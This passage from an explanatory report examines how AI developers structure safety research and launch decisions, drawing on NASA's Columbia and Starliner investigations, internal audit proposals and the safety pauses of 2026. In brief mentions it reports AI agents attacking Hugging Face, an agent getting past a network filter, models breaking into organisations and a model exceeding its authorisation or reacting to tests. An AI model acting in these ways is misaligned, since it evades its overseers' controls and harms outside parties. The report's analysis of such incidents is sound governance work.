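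By December 2026 the results were mixed and hard to attribute to the reorganisation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the memo becoming public, too soon for a new reporting line to have caused or prevented it. Afterwards OpenAI cut its training systems off from the live internet, began requiring structured safety arguments and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Integration may have helped, because a leader responsible for both research and safety can stop a training run without negotiating with another department. But OpenAI links the stricter safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and does not credit the new structure. A separate safety department might have won the same changes after the same scandal.

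### Google moves one of its teams away

In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would in early September move a team of about 90 people responsible for AI risks from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

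The move makes some sense, because governments are the main outside audience for tests of biological and nuclear risk, and Google's global affairs division deals with them. Outside DeepMind, the team also no longer answers to the executives who want to ship the next Gemini.

Members of Google's AI safety team told managers that moving into global affairs would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports internal concern that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Although the move separated the team from the people whose models it tested, it could still weaken the team's independence, because a lobbying department has a commercial interest of its own. It wants regulators to think well of Google's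 products, so it has a reason to prefer a mild report.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, still leads Google's technical safety teams from inside the laboratory, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). The company thus kept the people who work on how models learn close to the engineers, and moved people who test finished models and study their effects. That division is sensible, but Google's choice of where it moved the second group is much harder to defend.

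As of December 2026, no public evidence showed whether the team's tests had become better or worse. The most likely harm would be slow and invisible. Suppose that in the launch case the safety team moves to another part of the company and gets each new version of a model 10 days later than before. It finds the odd behaviour on 18 February instead of 8 February, so the six weeks of work end on 1 April. The delay now costs about $220 million in sales instead of $150 million. Because the safety team is further from the product team, its request costs more to grant and executives are more likely to refuse it.

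OpenAI's critics feared that its safety teams were too close to the people building models, while Google's staff feared that theirs were too far away. Both groups objected to safety teams having a boss whose main job gives that person a reason to want favorable results.

### Separate units under one senior team

Companies that develop new products have long faced a version of this problem. A new venture inside the old departments gets absorbed into their routines, while one outside them loses access to their money and skills. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries, and sorted the attempts by how each company had organised them.

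| Structure | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Teams drawn from several departments, outside the normal management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent teams without support from the hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Separate units, joined to the main business through a shared senior team | 15 | More than 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman call the successful structure "ambidextrous". The new unit has its own staff, processes and culture, but its head is on the same management team as the heads of the established businesses, so it can draw on their cash, customers and expertise. Eight projects began under another structure and switched to this one, and seven of them then did much better. These before-and-after comparisons are more persuasive than the table because they rule out the possibility that the ambidextrous companies simply had better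 ideas. Even so, there were only 35 attempts, the companies chose their own structures, and managers who reorganise a project may also give it more money.

One of their examples is the newspaper USA Today. Its website began as a separate unit with little connection to the paper, and struggled to get resources from executives who saw it as a rival. It did better after the publisher put the website's leaders on a senior team with the heads of the newspaper and the television business.

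The warning about isolation also applies to safety research, because a safety unit needs someone near the top who will fight for it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders and a promised budget, but its separate status did not help when managers refused its requests for chips.

The success rates do not carry over to safety units, because a product study counts success as a product that the company's leaders wanted, and everybody in the shared senior team gains when it arrives. A safety unit succeeds when it finds a problem, which may lose the senior team money. The publisher of USA Today also replaced bonuses tied to each division with a common bonus tied to growth across all three, so that the executives would help one another. In the launch case, that bonus would give every member of the senior team the same reason to refuse the three-week delay. A shared senior team makes cooperation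 easier, but whether its members cooperate on safety depends on what they are paid for.

### Research done wholly outside

Researchers who work outside a developer are free from the pressures of its shares, sales targets and promotions. Non-profit groups and government institutes already do a good deal of safety research, some of it excellent.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes, using a service OpenAI sold to the public that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set, though nobody had asked it to.

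OpenAI's own researchers then studied why, using their access to GPT-4o's internals. They found patterns that resembled a "toxic persona" and reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour. Outsiders had been able to discover the problem only because OpenAI sold the training service.

The main weakness of outside research is that it depends on AI companies for access to their models. In late 2023 Britain set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given it anything close to access before release. Access later improved, and that autumn and winter the institute and its American counterpart had limited time to jointly test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. No law required the companies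 to agree. Independent researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts, and in March 2024 more than 300 people signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety testing.

Even a willing developer withholds a lot from outside researchers. METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic, and architectures remain off limits. Developers have recently begun to let some outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives those evaluators more access, but still less than employees have.

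Money is another constraint. The British institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly a sixth of what the launch-case team's 3% of compute would cost at a developer with Anthropic's spending. It also has priority use of public supercomputers. These resources are enough to test other people's models and study smaller ones that companies publish for anyone to copy, but not to train a frontier model from scratch.

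Government funding also brings political pressure. In February 2025, ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers at both institutes have to study what the current government cares about. An independent non-profit avoids this pressure, but it may depend on a few donors, and its staff may hope to work for a frontier developer.

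Outside researchers do best on work that requires only access to the model. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes attempts to get round the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with dangerous requests. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but on biological misuse, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. This kind of result is more credible from outsiders, because a company has a commercial interest in saying that its own safeguards are improving.

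### Which tasks need closeness

"Safety research" covers tasks that differ greatly in how much they need from the people building and selling the model.

| Task | Closeness needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a model is trained | Daily work with engineers | The remedy has to go into the next run |
| Watching a model during training | Daily work with engineers | The behaviour may be hidden by the time training ends |
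| Explaining why a model behaves oddly | Frequent contact, training records, internal access | The cause is often a training choice that only the engineers remember |
| Testing for biological or hacking abilities | Early access, including versions without safeguards | Specialists are as likely to work elsewhere |
| Trying to break safeguards | Access to the model and its protections | Real attackers are outsiders too |
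| Studying effects on users | Usage data | The work needs records, not colleagues in the product team |
| Checking whether a company's evidence supports its claims | None, beyond the evidence | Distance makes the check believable |

Closeness in this table mostly means closeness to the engineers who train models. Hardly any task requires knowing the sales forecast, the price or the launch date, though testers do need to know how customers will use the model. A developer could therefore keep its trainers and safety researchers together and separate both from sales staff. This would not remove the pressure from rivals, which also affects the trainers, but it would do little harm to safety.

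In the launch case, an outside group with the model and enough chips could do part of the work after 8 February. It could rewrite the safety tests so that the model does not recognise them, then run them all again. But finding out why the model reacts to tests is a job for insiders. If an engineer remembers that a colleague added thousands of test-like tasks to the training in December, one conversation could save the team weeks.

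## Separating the decision instead of the research

The conversation with the engineer can happen only if researchers and engineers work near each other. A developer could therefore keep its safety researchers beside the people who train and sell the model, and give the launch decision to someone who is not responsible for sales. The main difficulty would be stopping executives from taking the decision back.

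### What the decision-maker needs

The strongest power to delay a launch is a required signature. A right to object is weaker, because the launch goes ahead if the person who holds the right says nothing. The difference matters most when tests are running late, because a launch that needs a signature waits by default, while otherwise somebody has to ask for more time.

Someone also has to be able to overrule the decision-maker, who could otherwise stop the company for years over a small doubt. The chief executive, the full board or an outside body could do this. The chief executive is the worst choice of the three because they usually set the launch date.

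The decision-maker needs a salary, staff and chips that the executives do not control, and a contract that the executives cannot decline to renew. Any override should also produce a dated document with names and reasons, with a copy sent to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator. Without a record, the chief executive can persuade the decision-maker in private, and nobody outside will know that they disagreed. OpenAI's safety and security committee, for example, can halt a release but keeps its decisions confidential.

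NASA, the American space agency, has tried several versions of this arrangement since 1986, and investigators have examined the results in unusual detail.

### Columbia's deadline

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers refused. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

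Part of the problem was a deadline. NASA's leaders had committed to completing the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and risked losing support in the White House and Congress if they failed. By late 2002, this meant preparing and launching 10 flights in less than 16 months. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In the monthly briefings for NASA's head, more than half of the slides typically dealt with the days of slack left in the schedule. To recover time, managers cut some of the testing and ran more tasks in parallel. Nobody had thought the deadline unreasonable when NASA adopted it in 2001, and managers had assumed that they could move it if necessary.

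When the investigators asked whether there had been undue pressure to meet it, senior managers said there had not. The workforce disagreed, and the investigators concluded that the evidence supported the workforce. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes their chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that the managers had denied the pressure "to a person". The managers may have been sincere, in which case an AI executive's sincere denial that launch dates affect safety testing is also weak evidence.

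In October 2002 foam from another shuttle's tank had gouged one of its boosters. For the first time, managers assigned a foam loss of this kind as an "action" rather than classifying it as an anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve formally. The deadline for explaining it slipped until after Columbia's launch. The investigators described the 2004 date as part of the environment in which managers made this decision, though they did not claim that it caused the decision. One worker told them that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does".

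The refusal to take pictures meant that the engineers had to prove Columbia was in danger without the images that could have proved it. Organisations that do dangerous work should require proof that an operation is safe, but the investigators wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof". The safety team in the launch case could end up in the same position if executives want evidence that the model is dangerous before they grant six weeks of tests, because the team needs those tests to produce the evidence.

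### The technical authority

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes. NASA created the office, but its head had no direct authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors reported that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia investigators found the same weakness 13 years later.

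They proposed something stronger. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* they called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would:

- set the technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body that could grant a waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a standard;
- decide what counted as an anomaly;
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch;
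- get its money directly from headquarters, with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

The power over waivers mattered because NASA had granted so many. It had waivers for 3,233 components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in 10 years. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins", according to Warwick.

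The investigators drew on two working models. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the people who control the technical requirements are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the director serves for at least eight years. The programme had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that works for the US Air Force, gives the Air Force a formal letter stating that a rocket is ready to launch. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The investigators credited its reviews with much of this difference, though the Air Force and commercial customers may also have bought different rockets.

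NASA only had to write a detailed plan for the authority before flying again. Its own review team agreed, in *Organizational Structure*, that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. Soon afterwards a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved much of it to engineering and safety managers at the field centres. These managers do not report to the programmes and can take disagreements up to the administrator.

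Discovery made the first flight after the accident in July 2005. A group of outside experts judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to meet before the flight, according to BTW Media, and Discovery then shed another large piece of foam. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA had turned requirements into "goals" when they proved difficult, which tells everyone "that nothing is mandatory".

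The first serious test of the authority came in 2006. NASA wanted to finish the space station by 2010 and had delivered a redesigned fuel tank before completing its safety tests, according to the news article *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. At the final review in June, the chief engineer and the head of safety opposed launching until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came home safely.

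Griffin's override was at least open. He had to give reasons, and the public knew who had disagreed. The crew also had a refuge. But the objectors could not stop the launch, and Griffin also answered to the White House for finishing the station. The safe landing doesn't show that he was right. Several earlier shuttles had lost foam and landed safely, and managers had taken those landings as evidence that foam was harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote most of one chapter of the Columbia report, warned in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) that schedule pressure still existed at NASA.

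It still existed in another form 18 years later. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station, and thruster failures briefly left it without full control as it approached. NASA eventually decided it was not safe to bring them home in it, and they stayed for more than eight months. NASA published its investigation in February 2026. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, the agency's desire to keep two companies able to carry crews had influenced its view of the risks. Roberto (2026) quotes a passage in which investigators blamed programme leaders and Boeing for "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*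 (2026).

NASA's advocates had a respectable argument, because a second spacecraft would make astronauts safer in the long run. AI executives make a similar argument when they say that a careful developer must not fall behind. It is harder for a technical authority to resist a senior official who believes that flying serves the mission than a manager who only wants to save money.

NASA's funding rule had the same gap. Paying engineers from headquarters protected them from pressure by the shuttle programme, but headquarters had set the 2004 date and sent out the screensaver. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to pay the decision-maker from the chief executive's office instead of the product budget. This would protect the decision-maker from an ambitious product manager, but not from a chief executive who has just declared a code red.

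### What an internal auditor would add

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to senior executives. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these developers should have one too, and found no sign that any did. He explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

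Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from executives, so they need another source of information. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, and challenge convenient conclusions. They could also check whether a developer keeps its promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. A pause is so expensive that those involved have a strong reason to judge the safeguards good enough. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers, who might trust them more than their own managers.

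Internal auditors do not make the launch decision, but they can find out whether the person who does had the full results and whether anyone pressured them. They could also use records that outsiders lack to check whether requests for compute are refused more often shortly before launches.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, audits of surrounding systems such as access controls, and audits of governance, including who may approve a release or override a safeguard. Governance audits are the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but they can give false comfort. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures in 2017, and hackers still got in through a known weakness it had not repaired. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is for the company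 to employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the most secret material can then stay with the head of audit.

Speed is a bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases come about 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three launches. Even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks. If auditors in the launch case began on 8 February, they would finish between 22 March and 5 April. That would be too late to improve the launch decision, though examining it afterwards might make the next one more careful.

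Schuett concedes that audit slows people down, that few candidates understand both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. After Challenger, NASA's safety office was independent only formally. Because of these problems, Schuett also wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

### Who decided to pause in 2026?

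There were several real decisions to stop or delay in the second half of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

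Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

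| Decision | Who announced or took it | Who else could have compelled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | The company | Possibly its safety committee, whose powers are clearest over releases |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The company | Its safety committee, which has not said whether it did |
| Anthropic's paused environments | The company | Nobody directly, since its trust can only replace directors |
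| Meta's delayed Muse model | Zuckerberg's company | Nobody, since he controls most of the votes |

As far as the public record shows, management made all these decisions and no structure forced it to. The decisions are still evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of a schedule. But most of them followed incidents that had become public or soon would. By September a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, so carrying on as before would have had serious drawbacks too.

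GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the launch case, because an internal test result stopped a planned release. But OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it lost an upgrade but kept its main product. Anthropic's pause affected training, and the company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing the pause. No developer has yet shown what it would do if a doubtful result threatened the model that earns most of its revenue.

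### A pledge that its author rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

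A serious and familiar defence of the change is that a careful developer who stops leaves the field to careless ones. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, which give outsiders more to check. Six months later, it paused some of its training, although no pledge required it to.

But the new condition removes the promise when revenue pressure is strongest. In the variant of the launch case where a rival plans to launch on 10 March, the developer leads by nine days. Hardly anyone would call that lead significant, so the policy would not require a pause.

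The company that made the promise was also free to withdraw it. Schuett notes that the earlier policy required Anthropic's board to approve any update, which is a check on managers, but the directors are part of the company that the promise bound. The SpaceRef critique of NASA applies here too. A stronger rule would let the developer tighten its commitments immediately but loosen them only after a year's wait and with the consent of someone outside the company. A year spans about three model releases, so no executive could loosen the commitments to save a particular launch.

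### Evaluators in the building and a White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies promised evaluators access, which lets them see a problem early and means they may be able to tell the public, but gives them no power to delay a launch.

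Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment showed. Gomez and colleagues describe an earlier METR review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. That review relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk, which OpenAI's October dismissals may have reduced. A developer could give embedded evaluators a role in launch decisions by requiring their written statement before a launch, as it could for its own evaluators.

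On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days later he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

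A board committee with the right to delay launches would be a large change at Meta but a small one at OpenAI, which already has such a committee. A committee that only receives reports would change little at either company. As of December 2026, no American authority had the legal power to make a signatory appoint an auditor or to see the auditor's findings. As with Britain's audit firms, much depends on whether the companies expect legislation to follow if they ignore the accord.

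### The launch case with an independent decision-maker

Suppose the developer has a release panel of three people. They serve single eight-year terms, hold no shares, and are paid from a fund the company does not control. No model goes on sale without their signature. The full board can overrule them, but only by a recorded vote, and a copy of the reasons goes to the state's attorney general the same day.

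On 8 February the safety team reports the odd behaviour and asks for six weeks and double the compute. The panel agrees that the older safety results may be unreliable and declines to sign for 1 March. The researchers still sit near the engineers, so an engineer who remembers that test-like tasks went into the training in December could tell them. If that saves three weeks, the work ends on 1 March and the delay costs nothing. Otherwise, the launch moves to 22 March and the delay costs $150 million.

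With $500 million a week at stake and a rival launching on 10 March, the chief executive would probably go to the board. The directors could overrule the panel, as Griffin overruled his engineers, but they would have to explain in writing why the unexplained behaviour was acceptable, and lawyers would read that document after an accident. Some directors would vote for the launch anyway. Others would look for a compromise, such as releasing the model on 1 March to a few hundred customers whose use the company could monitor closely. A limited release would be the nearest equivalent to the shelter that made the 2006 shuttle flight tolerable.

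A required signature also reduces the risk that nobody will ask for a delay. The panel can refuse to sign because the evidence is thin, even if the team was too worried about its shares to write up the result. But it cannot object to a missing test that neither it nor the team has thought of. If the team was short of chips throughout January, the panel may sign in good faith for a model that nobody has examined properly. It therefore needs to see which compute requests the team was denied, as well as the team's results.

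The panel might also be too cautious. Its members gain nothing from a launch, and the public will blame them for an accident, so they have a reason to ask for one more test every time. A developer that loses three weeks on each release may fall behind rivals with no panel, and its executives will then have a good argument for abolishing the panel. One remedy is to make each refusal expire after six weeks unless the panel renews it with written reasons, which the company can publish. Another is to require every large developer to have a panel, so that none gains an advantage by going without one.
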